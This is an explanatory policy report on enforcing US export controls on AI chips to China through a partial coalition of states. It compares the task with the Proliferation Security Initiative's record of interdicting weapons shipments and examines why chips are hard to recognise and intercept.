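# Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls Through a Partial Coalition of States

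## What the controls cover and whom they bind

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence from its government before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, to keep the most capable chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the policy, justified it by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

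Factories in Taiwan make most of the controlled AI chips, companies in several countries build them into servers, and a shipment may cross two or three more borders before it reaches a buyer. American officials have no right to search cargo at any of those stops. The effectiveness of the controls therefore depends partly on other governments' customs officers, and each government can choose whether to help.

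### From the designer to the data centre

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many thousands of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. Customers usually buy chips in servers, most of which hold eight, and wire hundreds or thousands of servers together in a data centre. Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one H100.

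Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces several routes by which the finished chips reach users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with the final customer and instead sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. Servers become hard to track at this stage because one may pass through four companies in three countries, and each company may know only the one before it and the one after.

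### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 rule created two entries on the US control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is built into a server. Sellers need a licence to export either item to China, to send it there from a third country, or to transfer it between parties inside China. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means it refuses them.

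The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it crossed two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept its chips' processing power, slowed their data exchange, and continued to sell the resulting versions, the A800 and H800, to China legally.

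In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The main tier now covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, a threshold the H100 exceeds with nearly 16,000. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP divided by their area is 5.92 or more. This density test is meant to stop buyers from combining small chips to match the power of a large one. The same package, introduced in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), extended the controls to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extended them to companies headquartered in China or Macau that take delivery elsewhere, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

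Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2024 sales of the chip in China at $12–15 billion. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself. Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

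In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than Nvidia's best chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that bringing the chips through the United States also lets Washington collect a 25 percent tariff on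 them when they arrive from Taiwan.

The easier review for H200 exports to China applies only to chips shipped from the United States. BIS still presumes denial if the same chip would ship from a warehouse in Malaysia. A customs officer in a third country who finds H200s on their way to China therefore cannot assume the shipment is lawful just because the United States now allows sales of the chip to China.

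Beijing then held back much of what Washington had allowed. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to congressional records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Yet in July the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences, but most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Of the several reasons Brookings offers, the most persuasive is that Beijing wants to protect its own chipmakers and learned from the H20 that Washington may withdraw a permission at any time.

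By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Those figures would imply about $4,000 a chip, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands, so either the stock is smaller or Nvidia has not booked most of it as revenue. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS those chips have already arrived there.

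The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. BIS now requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and also for chips going to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which exporters now need a licence whoever the buyer is. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

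| Shipment | US treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker, from the United States to a buyer in China or Macau | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| The same chip, sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| Anything stronger, to China | Presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip, to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Presumption of denial |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies if the seller reports the sale |
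| To the United Arab Emirates | Licence usually needed, presumption of approval |
| To most other countries, Germany and Japan among them | No licence unless the customer or its use triggers one |

This may not last, because Congress is considering bills that would let it block chip licences and would require location tracking on advanced processors. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the open question is how far and how fast Congress will tighten the rules. BIS is also taking comments on the November rule until January.

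### A legal claim abroad without the power to search

American officials describe the reach of these rules as "the law follows the goods", a phrase quoted by Avellar and Grunewald. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports (sending goods on from the first country of import to another) and transfers within a foreign country. A chip falls under that authority if it is of US origin, if it is a foreign product with more than a set share of controlled American content, or if it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment, even if no part of it was ever in the United States. The last ground, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for chips from Taiwanese factories, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November.

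A Malaysian reseller that buys servers from a Taiwanese builder and flies them to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law, even though neither sale takes place on American territory. BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority and put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom others may not ship controlled American goods without a licence. The Justice Department can indict the reseller's director.

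The United States needs other governments' help to enforce its controls abroad. An arrest in Malaysia requires Malaysian police, and a trial in the United States requires extradition. Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since it takes access to records and perhaps an on-site inspection. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad, which can be broad, from its power to act on another state's soil, which requires that state's consent. BIS officers do visit foreign buyers to check that the goods are there, but only with the host government's consent. Only a Malaysian officer can open a crate in a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur airport against the owner's will, and that officer needs grounds under Malaysian law.

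The chain of sales also weakens the claim. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of the plan. BIS reads that word broadly, so a seller that sees suspicious signs must ask questions and may not deliberately stay ignorant. Still, a builder that checked its distributor in good faith has probably met its obligations, and liability then falls on the small foreign firms that American agencies find hardest to reach.

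Washington does have leverage over governments. In the November rule, BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements on them, or lowering their standing in the US export system. Such threats may persuade a government to inspect cargo, but that government would still have to carry out the inspections.

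### Terms for goods on the move

Enforcement abroad has its own vocabulary, and several of the words sound interchangeable when they are not.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | Stopping, inspecting and, if the law allows, seizing goods while they are moving | Customs officers open a pallet marked "adapters", find AI servers and keep them |
| Transit | Passage through a country without a change of aircraft or ship | A cargo plane from Taipei refuels in Dubai with the servers still on board |
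| Transshipment | Passage through a country with a change of aircraft or ship | Handlers in Singapore move a crate from a Taipei flight to a Hong Kong flight |
| Re-export | Sending goods on from the first country of import to another | A Singapore firm imports servers and later sells them to a Thai university |
| Diversion | Moving goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed | An exporter declares a Malaysian customer and the servers go to Shenzhen |
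| Free trade zone | An area of a port or airport where goods can wait or change hands without formally entering the country | A trader sells servers to another trader while they sit in an airport warehouse, before any import declaration |
| Catch-all control | A rule requiring a permit for unlisted goods when the seller knows or suspects a forbidden use or user | A chip below every threshold needs a permit because the buyer designs missiles |

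Most re-export and transshipment is ordinary, lawful trade, and diverted chips can pass as part of it. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises three American prosecutions, two of which show how diversion works. In the case known as Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Its members had the chips delivered to warehouses in the United States, replaced the maker's labels with those of an invented brand, and declared the goods as adapters. The other case concerns ALX Solutions, a Californian company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. Its founders allegedly shipped chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and listed the forwarders as the final customers, although forwarders move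 cargo for others. Payment came from China. An officer who checked only the declared destination would have had no reason to stop the shipments.

### Four roles a state can play

Supplier states, mainly the United States and Taiwan, are home to the companies that design the chips, make them or build them into servers. Cargo passes through transit points on its way elsewhere, and host states contain the data centres where the chips are installed and used. For these controls, the destination is China. A coalition member can help enforce the controls as a supplier, transit point or host, and the gap left by a non-member depends on which of these roles it has.

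Every chip starts in one of a few supplier states. If Taiwan did not take part, servers could leave its airports without anyone there checking the declared customer, and everyone further along the route would be relying on unverified papers. This would affect all shipments at once. When suppliers take part, officials can refuse a doubtful sale before anything ships, which is far easier than finding the chips later.

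Smugglers can choose among many transit points. If ten airports could handle the cargo and nine inspect it, the nine will catch careless smugglers and those already committed to a route. Anyone who learns which airport does not inspect can ship through it by accepting a longer journey or an extra middleman. One absent transit state can therefore undo much of the others' work, though how much depends on whether it has the flights, freight forwarders and traders to handle the diverted cargo.

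In a host state, the problem begins after chips are lawfully delivered. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips because companies built data centres there, many to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review. Once the servers are installed, border officers do not see them again unless someone ships them out. Without the host government's help, outsiders cannot easily count the servers and may not notice for months that some are missing.

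The controls have to work without China's help. No Chinese official will check for BIS whether the declared end user, the organisation that finally uses the goods, is the real one, and Tang and Tran expect even the conditions on licensed H200s to be hard to audit once the chips are in China. Beijing does stop chips at its border, but it does so to steer its own industry. The last foreign airport before China is therefore the last place where the enforcing states can act.

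Many states play several roles in the supply chain. Singapore's firms resell servers, its airport transships them and its data centres house them, so its choices affect several gaps in the controls. A government can also choose differently for each role. Searching a few more air shipments is a small burden, but telling its data-centre industry whom it may serve could be a large one.

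## The Proliferation Security Initiative: interdiction by volunteers since 2003

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary arrangement that the United States and ten partners founded in 2003. Its members, now 116, agree to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons), the missiles that carry them and the materials for making either. Governments trying to stop missile parts and centrifuges at the time had the same difficulty Washington now has with chips, because the cargo passed through ports where only local officers could open it. The PSI does not cover chips, but its record of more than twenty years is some of the best evidence of how states behave when nothing obliges them to inspect cargo for a foreign government.

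### The So San

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped a freighter called the So San in the Arabian Sea. The US Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes the ship as North Korean-flagged, while NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a chronology by an American nonproliferation organisation, describes it as Cambodian-registered, with a North Korean crew and no flag on display. North Korea's registry held no ship of that name, so the Spaniards could lawfully board it as a ship without a nationality.

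They found 15 Scud missiles, 15 warheads and a chemical for the missiles' fuel on board. Yemen then claimed the cargo. The sale broke no law that Spain or the United States could enforce, because North Korea, Yemen and Cambodia did not belong to the voluntary group of supplier states that limits missile exports. The two governments let the ship sail on after Yemen reportedly promised not to pass the missiles to anyone else.

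Spain could legally stop and search the ship but not seize its cargo. Officers can seize cargo only if a law already prohibits it, whether the cargo is missiles or servers.

President George W. Bush announced the Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003, and the 11 founding states settled its text over the next three months. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Initiative would have changed the outcome for the So San, and it probably could not have, since the founders made no new law. The UN Security Council later made new law in Resolution 1874, which sets procedures for intercepting weapons on their way to or from North Korea.

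### What endorsing states undertake

A state joins by endorsing the text that the founders agreed in Paris in September 2003, published on the Initiative's website as the *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018). Endorsing states commit to stopping, alone or together, transfers of the listed goods to and from "states or non-state actors of proliferation concern". They also agree to exchange information quickly, protect one another's secrets, and strengthen their own laws where those fall short. The more specific commitments depend on where the cargo is.

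| Where the cargo is | What the endorsing state undertakes |
|---|---|
| With its own carriers | Not to transport the cargo, and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so |
| On a ship flying its flag | To board, search and seize, on its own initiative or when another state shows good cause |
| On a ship flying its flag that another state wants to board | To "seriously consider" consenting |
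| On any ship in its ports or coastal waters | To take "appropriate actions" to stop, search and seize |
| On an aircraft crossing its airspace | To make the aircraft land for inspection, or to refuse it passage in advance |
| At a port or airfield that traffickers use for transshipment | To inspect the ships and aircraft and seize what it finds |

All of this applies only to cargo under reasonable suspicion, and only as far as the state's own laws and international law permit. The wording is softer where foreigners would do the boarding. The last row is closest to the chip trade because it describes what a Singaporean or Malaysian officer would have to do with a crate between two flights.

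Endorsing states do not promise to grant any particular request. A government can receive an American tip, judge the evidence too thin and let the ship leave without breaking any obligation. In the *Joint Statement of the 2023 High-Level Political Meeting (HLPM)* (2023), members described endorsement as a "political commitment", so no court can enforce it. The initiative has no secretariat. The Operational Experts Group, made up of experts from 21 states, plans the exercises. The costs are small. For fiscal year 2017, for example, Congress let the Pentagon commit $4 million from one of its threat-reduction programmes.

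### How a stop works

No customs service can open everything that passes through a large port, so an interdiction starts with someone, usually an intelligence service, identifying a suspect ship, flight or container. The state that holds this information passes it to a state that can act, and must disclose enough to show good cause without exposing its source. This is why the Principles include a commitment to protect classified information.

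Officials then choose where to stop the ship. On the high seas a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, but in port it comes under the port state's law. The easiest course is therefore to get the ship into a willing state's port, either by asking the owner to divert it or by waiting for its next call. Officials use whatever lawful ground they can find, a method the Congressional Research Service calls the "broken tail-light scenario", after the police officer who pulls a car over for a minor fault in order to look inside. The Suez Canal is useful because its many regulations give the authorities reasons to delay a ship.

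If a ship will not enter a friendly port, officials need the flag state's consent to board it at sea. The ship can get away while they try to find the right person in a foreign ministry in the middle of the night. The United States signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 countries between 2004 and 2010, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. These typically give the flag state two hours to refuse. These three were sensible partners because they have the largest registries by tonnage, and more than 70 percent of commercial ships sail under a flag other than that of their owner's country.

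Permission from the flag state does not guarantee that a ship will be boarded. In 2011 an American destroyer intercepted the MV Light, a Belize-flagged ship from North Korea that officials suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize gave permission under its boarding agreement with the United States, but those in charge of the ship refused to let the boarding party on, and the Americans did not board by force. The ship returned to North Korea without delivering its cargo to the suspected buyer, but the cargo was never inspected and nobody outside learned what it was.

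States cannot board an aircraft in flight, but they can refuse it overflight, order it to land, or inspect it at a scheduled stop. These measures matter more for chips, which usually travel by air.

Once inspectors reach the cargo, they have to recognise it. A Scud missile is easy to identify, but a steel plate or an industrial cooler could be going to a factory or to a weapons programme. Whether officers can then seize the goods depends on the law of the place where the goods are. The Congressional Research Service notes that a boarding agreement may allow officers onto a ship without allowing them to keep its cargo, which is why the Initiative's members put so much effort into domestic statutes. Officers without a statute that permits seizure can still delay the goods or persuade the carrier to return them.

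Government ships and aircraft are exempt at every stage, so a determined state can avoid interdiction by sending its own plane. In the summer of 2002, a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea. Even if the Initiative had existed then, no member could have lawfully stopped the plane.

### American officers in foreign ports

The Container Security Initiative, which the US customs service launched a year before the PSI, instead places American officers in foreign ports beside their local counterparts. The American officers use shipping data and intelligence to identify containers that might conceal a terrorist weapon, and the two services screen those containers before they leave for the United States. According to the US government, the programme grew to 58 ports, which handle 85 percent of the container traffic bound for US ports.

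Its members include Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Port Klang in Malaysia, Laem Chabang in Thailand and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, which all joined between 2003 and 2005. Shanghai and Shenzhen joined in the same period, within months of Beijing's refusal to join the PSI, so Beijing evidently did not object to foreign customs officers as such. Exports from participating ports enter the United States more smoothly, and partner governments may post their own officers to American ports in return, as Japan and Canada have done.

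Chips bound for China move in the opposite direction. The United States controls entry to its market, so it can reward ports that help screen incoming goods, but a port that ignores servers leaving for Shenzhen faces no automatic penalty. Washington would have to impose one, and BIS's November warning about import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion looks like an attempt to do so. Still, the Container Security Initiative may be a better model than the PSI for daily enforcement. Its officers check ordinary shipping records all the time, while a PSI stop usually depends on a tip about a particular cargo.

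### Who stopped the BBC China

The PSI's most famous success may not have been a PSI operation. In October 2003, a month after the Paris meeting, the German-owned ship BBC China left Dubai and passed through the Suez Canal carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The black-market network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was selling the parts, which came from Malaysia, to Libya. The United States reportedly asked the ship's owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors found the parts. In December Libya gave up its secret weapons programmes.

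Bush administration officials quickly and repeatedly credited the Initiative with the seizure. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. But Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, calling the operation "separate" from the Initiative and tracing it to earlier work on the Khan network. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed with Wolf and said it was done only "in the spirit of PSI". By the end of May 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was more cautiously calling the Initiative a "framework for action" for the interception, four days after she had claimed the interception as a PSI success. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, replied that nobody can really say whether a joint operation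 by member states counts as a PSI operation, and that the question misses the point.

Wolf's version is more convincing. He was in charge of the subject, he had no obvious reason to play down his own department's success, and Germany had been stopping such shipments before the Initiative existed. Rademaker's reply is fair, but it leaves no way to tell whether the Initiative makes any difference.

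The cargo's route matters more here than who gets credit for stopping it. Malaysia did not endorse the Initiative until 2014, and the parts left Malaysia and passed through Dubai unstopped. Two members, Germany and Italy, could still catch them because the ship's owner was German and the route to Libya ran through the Suez Canal and past Italian ports. A partial coalition can make up for an inactive state at the start of a route if the goods must later come within a member's reach, but a cargo plane can fly from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen without landing anywhere else.

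### The record since 2003

About 60 states had endorsed the Principles by the middle of 2005, and 107 had by 2019. A drive in Africa and the Pacific added several small states in 2024, and Tonga was the ninth state to endorse that year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024). The *Endorsing States List* (2024) on the Initiative's website has 116 names, and members gave the same figure in a joint statement that the Australian Department of Defence (2025) published in December.

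Most of the visible activity is training. Members held more than 85 exercises and workshops between 2003 and 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* (2022). One of the largest was Deep Sabre II, which Singapore hosted in October 2009 with about 2,000 personnel, 18 ships and eight aircraft from 19 countries. Participants talked through a scenario, intercepted a merchant ship at sea, and brought it into harbour for civilian agencies to search. Malaysia, India and Pakistan sent observers. Singapore ran the exercise again in 2016 and 2021, and the 2021 exercise had 130 participants, some online. The latest exercise in the Asia-Pacific series drew experts from 26 countries and took place off Japan in December 2025.

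A few PSI exercises have dealt with air cargo, which is the most relevant kind of cargo for chip controls. Germany held one at Frankfurt airport, Lithuania held one in 2007, and Japan held one in 2012. Navies and coast guards have dominated the other exercises.

Published interdictions are much rarer than exercises. Rice said in May 2005 that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. A year later Robert Joseph, another senior State Department official, put the number at roughly two dozen for the twelve months to April 2006. Neither gave much detail. The fullest public account is a paper that the United States handed to members in 2008, which the Arms Control Association summarises. It describes five cases:

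- In February 2005 a European government refused an export licence for coolers that American intelligence believed were for Iran's nuclear programme.
- In November 2006 a state stopped steel plates that Iran could have used in missiles and returned them to the country of origin.
- In February 2007 authorities acting on shared intelligence intercepted American equipment on its way to Syria.
- In April 2007 an Asian country stopped a shipment to Iran of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel.
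- In June 2007 a country refused overflight to a Syrian aircraft bound for North Korea, on intelligence about missile components.

The list of successes that members were willing to describe includes no boarding on the high seas. One case was stopped at the licensing office, and another needed only a refusal by air traffic authorities. Most of the successes came from officials using ordinary powers on their own territory after someone had told them what to look for. This is encouraging for chip controls, since customs and licensing offices already exist everywhere that chips go.

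Secrecy is one reason so little is published about the Initiative's results. A published case can reveal how an intelligence service learned of a shipment, and the 2008 paper leaves most of the cooperating countries unnamed. The other reason is that the Initiative's effect is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States was already cooperating on interdictions before 2003, so some of the stops might have happened anyway, and that a rise in interdictions could reflect better intelligence or more smuggling. Denmark's ambassador to Washington claimed in 2005 that missile shipments had fallen "significantly" since the Initiative began, but Boese gives no figures to support the claim. Congress's auditors asked for performance indicators in 2006 and were still asking in 2012.

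### The states that stayed out

China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and South Africa are missing from the list. Russia is also missing, although it joined in 2004, belonged to the Operational Experts Group and was still listed as a member in 2018.

China has objected to the Initiative's method. When the group still had only its 11 founders, Liu Jieyi, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that China was "fully opposed to proliferation" but had serious reservations about how the group would stop ships and planes, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that Zhang Yan, who later headed the same department, gave the legality of interdictions as the reason for staying out. China had already acted on that view in the Security Council, where it had the word "interdict" removed from the draft of Resolution 1540.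 Since 2004, that resolution has required every state to control weapons materials and police its borders for them.

China's position has not softened since. Asked about European seizures of tankers carrying Russian oil, a spokesman said China opposes "illicit unilateral sanctions", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference record of June 9 (2026). Beijing would presumably put American chip controls in the same category.

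China's absence greatly weakens the Initiative in its most important case, North Korea. North Korea's only open land borders are with China and Russia, and neither now takes part. Even if members watch the sea routes closely, a lorry can still cross the Yalu River into China.

Indonesia, whose waters include some of the world's busiest straits, turned down a personal request to join from US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in March 2006 because it said the Initiative violated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its defence minister suggested cooperating case by case a few months later, but Indonesia has never endorsed the Initiative. South Korea stayed out for six years because it feared provoking North Korea, which had warned that it would treat South Korean membership as an "act of war". South Korea joined on 26 May 2009, the day after a North Korean nuclear test.

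Malaysia and Thailand took longer to endorse the initiative. Malaysia observed exercises in 2007 and 2009 before endorsing in 2014. Thailand endorsed in 2012, but in 2009 it had stopped a North Korean shipment of arms and missile technology based on American intelligence. Formal membership is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will act on a good tip. Taiwan is not on the list of participants, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it has also taken part in interdictions.

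Only some of the countries involved in the chip trade have joined the initiative. Of the five countries that BIS singled out in November for diversion risk, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have endorsed the Principles, but Indonesia and Brazil have not. The United Arab Emirates and Vietnam have also endorsed them. The governments of Singapore and Malaysia, whose help a chip coalition would need, therefore have some experience of joint interdiction, though for goods that almost everyone agrees are dangerous.

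### Is it lawful, and does it work?

Critics in China, Indonesia and India have argued that a self-selected group has no right to stop ships on the open sea, where the law guarantees free navigation, and that any power to do so should come from the United Nations. Members reply that they claim no such power. Under the Principles they act only within existing law, which in practice means in their own ports and waters, on their own ships, or with the flag state's consent. *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* (Su 2012), a study that offers a Chinese perspective, concludes that actions under the Initiative have largely been lawful.

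The complaint about who makes the rules is harder to answer. The United States had not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so American officials were in a weak position to press other states on it. Admiral Patrick Walsh told a Senate committee in 2008 that remaining outside the convention was holding back the Initiative's expansion.

Critics doubt the Initiative's effectiveness because everything in it is voluntary. Participation varies from state to state, and in April 2005 even Germany, a founding member, authorised the export of a crane that Iran could have used in its missile programme. Supporters answer that the exercises and boarding agreements build habits and contacts, so an official who receives a tip knows whom to call and what the law allows. Some members of Congress praised the Initiative for achieving results without an international bureaucracy or "formal permission that often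 never comes". Wolf, who had said it did not deserve credit for the BBC China interdiction, still thought it valuable "if made to work", because it raised smugglers' costs and narrowed their routes.

Wolf's judgement seems about right. The Initiative has probably made willing states faster and better prepared, but there is little sign that it has persuaded unwilling states to take part. It took a North Korean nuclear test to change South Korea's position.

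### Why chips fall outside it

The Principles cover weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and "related materials". They would be unlikely to support interdicting AI chips bound for China, even if a lawyer argued that the chips are "related materials" because BIS justified its 2022 rule partly by China's use of advanced computing to design weapons. The participants in each operation decide which countries are of "proliferation concern", and it is hard to imagine Singapore or Malaysia putting China, a recognised nuclear power and a major trading partner, in that category.

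Members have been updating their agenda, but not to cover chips. *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023) reports that at the anniversary meeting on Jeju Island, members committed to dealing with cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", in which know-how is passed on without a physical shipment. The joint statement from Japan in December 2025 repeats both points, still in connection with weapons of mass destruction, and does not mention chips.

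Extending the Initiative to AI chips would also deprive it of much of its support. Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have laws against trafficking in weapons materials, so an officer almost anywhere should have some legal ground for holding centrifuge parts. Members sometimes continue without a UN mandate. When the Security Council's limits on Iran's missile programme were about to lapse in October 2023, a group of them pledged in the *Joint Statement on UN Security Council Resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023) to keep acting against the missile trade. But the Council had once approved that policy, and it will not approve one against chips for China, which has a veto.

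There seems to be no published proposal to extend the Initiative to AI chips or to create a similar one for them. Writers who look to arms control for a model have mostly chosen institutions that restrain sellers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for guarding advanced chips the way enriched uranium is guarded, draws on the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, where exporting states coordinate their licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This preference is understandable because few states supply the chips.

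An essay in The Republic of Agora (2024) proposes the nearest thing to a PSI for chips. Only sellers and logistics companies with advance approval would handle the chips, which would leave smugglers fewer routes. Regional units, each staffed by a few BIS experts and customs officers on loan from partner countries, would watch those routes, share intelligence, and profile and interdict suspicious shipments. The units' daily work would resemble the Container Security Initiative more than a naval exercise.

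## How AI chips differ from the goods interdiction was built for

Customs officers and navies developed interdiction to catch missiles, centrifuge parts and chemical weapons precursors. They have also had to look for dual-use electronics, cheap commercial components that work in both washing machines and missiles. AI chips share some traits with each of these goods. The first column of the table shows whether each trait makes chip controls easier or harder to enforce.

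| Trait | AI chips | Missiles | Centrifuge parts | Chemical precursors | Ordinary electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful buyers (harder) | Data centres almost everywhere | Armed forces | Few | Whole industries | Nearly everyone |
| Recognition (harder) | Looks like any other server | By shape, unless dismantled | By a specialist | By a chemical test | By part number |
| Usual carriage (harder) | Air | Sea | Sea or air | Sea | Any |
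| Usable from another country (harder) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Makers (easier) | A handful of companies | State arms industries | Many precision workshops | Many chemical plants | Many companies |
| Quantity that matters (easier) | Thousands, to train a leading model | One | Hundreds or more | Kilograms to tonnes | Dozens per weapon |
| Useful life (easier) | A few years | Decades | Decades | Years | Decades |
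| Can report its location (easier) | Potentially | No | No | No | Rarely |

### Traits that help smugglers

Traders declare goods under customs codes, the first six digits of which are the same in nearly every country. AI chips have no code of their own. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) lists three possible codes for the chips that the United States now taxes at 25 percent: 8471.50 for processing units, 8471.80 for other computer units and 8473.30 for computer parts. Importers use the same codes for ordinary computer equipment, so the agency had to define the taxable chips by performance. One of its two performance bands, which covers the H200, requires a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The duty does not apply to goods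 under the three codes that fall outside both bands.

An officer in Kuala Lumpur who sees customs code 8471.50 on a form learns only that the crate holds a computer. Trade statistics have the same weakness. According to the World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade data, the codes do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

Opening a crate helps inspectors less with AI chips than with weapons. Port detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, and a laboratory can test a drum of chemicals, but a chip gives off nothing distinctive. Neither does a missile or a centrifuge part, though inspectors can usually recognize a missile by its shape. The So San's crew had hidden its missiles under bags of cement, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that there were 40,000 bags and that the missiles were in pieces. Once the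 boarding party moved the cement, it knew what it had found. With a server, an officer has to read the model number, know whether that model is controlled, and work out whether this buyer may have it.

Chinese sellers told journalists that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An X-ray would expose the false label. A crate correctly marked "servers" but with a false customer on the form is harder to catch because so many similar crates are lawful.

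Lawful demand for AI chips in Southeast Asia is large and hard to estimate. Grunewald and Fist note that sales to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and they doubt that the region needed so many chips, since fewer AI companies were founded there between 2013 and 2024 than in Germany alone. But the number of local start-ups is weak evidence of demand, because a Malaysian data centre may serve customers on other continents. Enforcers face the same difficulty, since almost any chip import figure has an innocent explanation, whereas a country with no missile force has no innocent reason to import Scuds.

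Chips also travel by air. Boeing's *777-8 Freighter* lists a range of 9,260 kilometres with a full load for the older 777 Freighter, the standard large cargo plane, which is enough to reach every large Chinese city from Southeast Asia's airports. Intelligence officers had time to follow the So San at sea, but a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes only a few hours.

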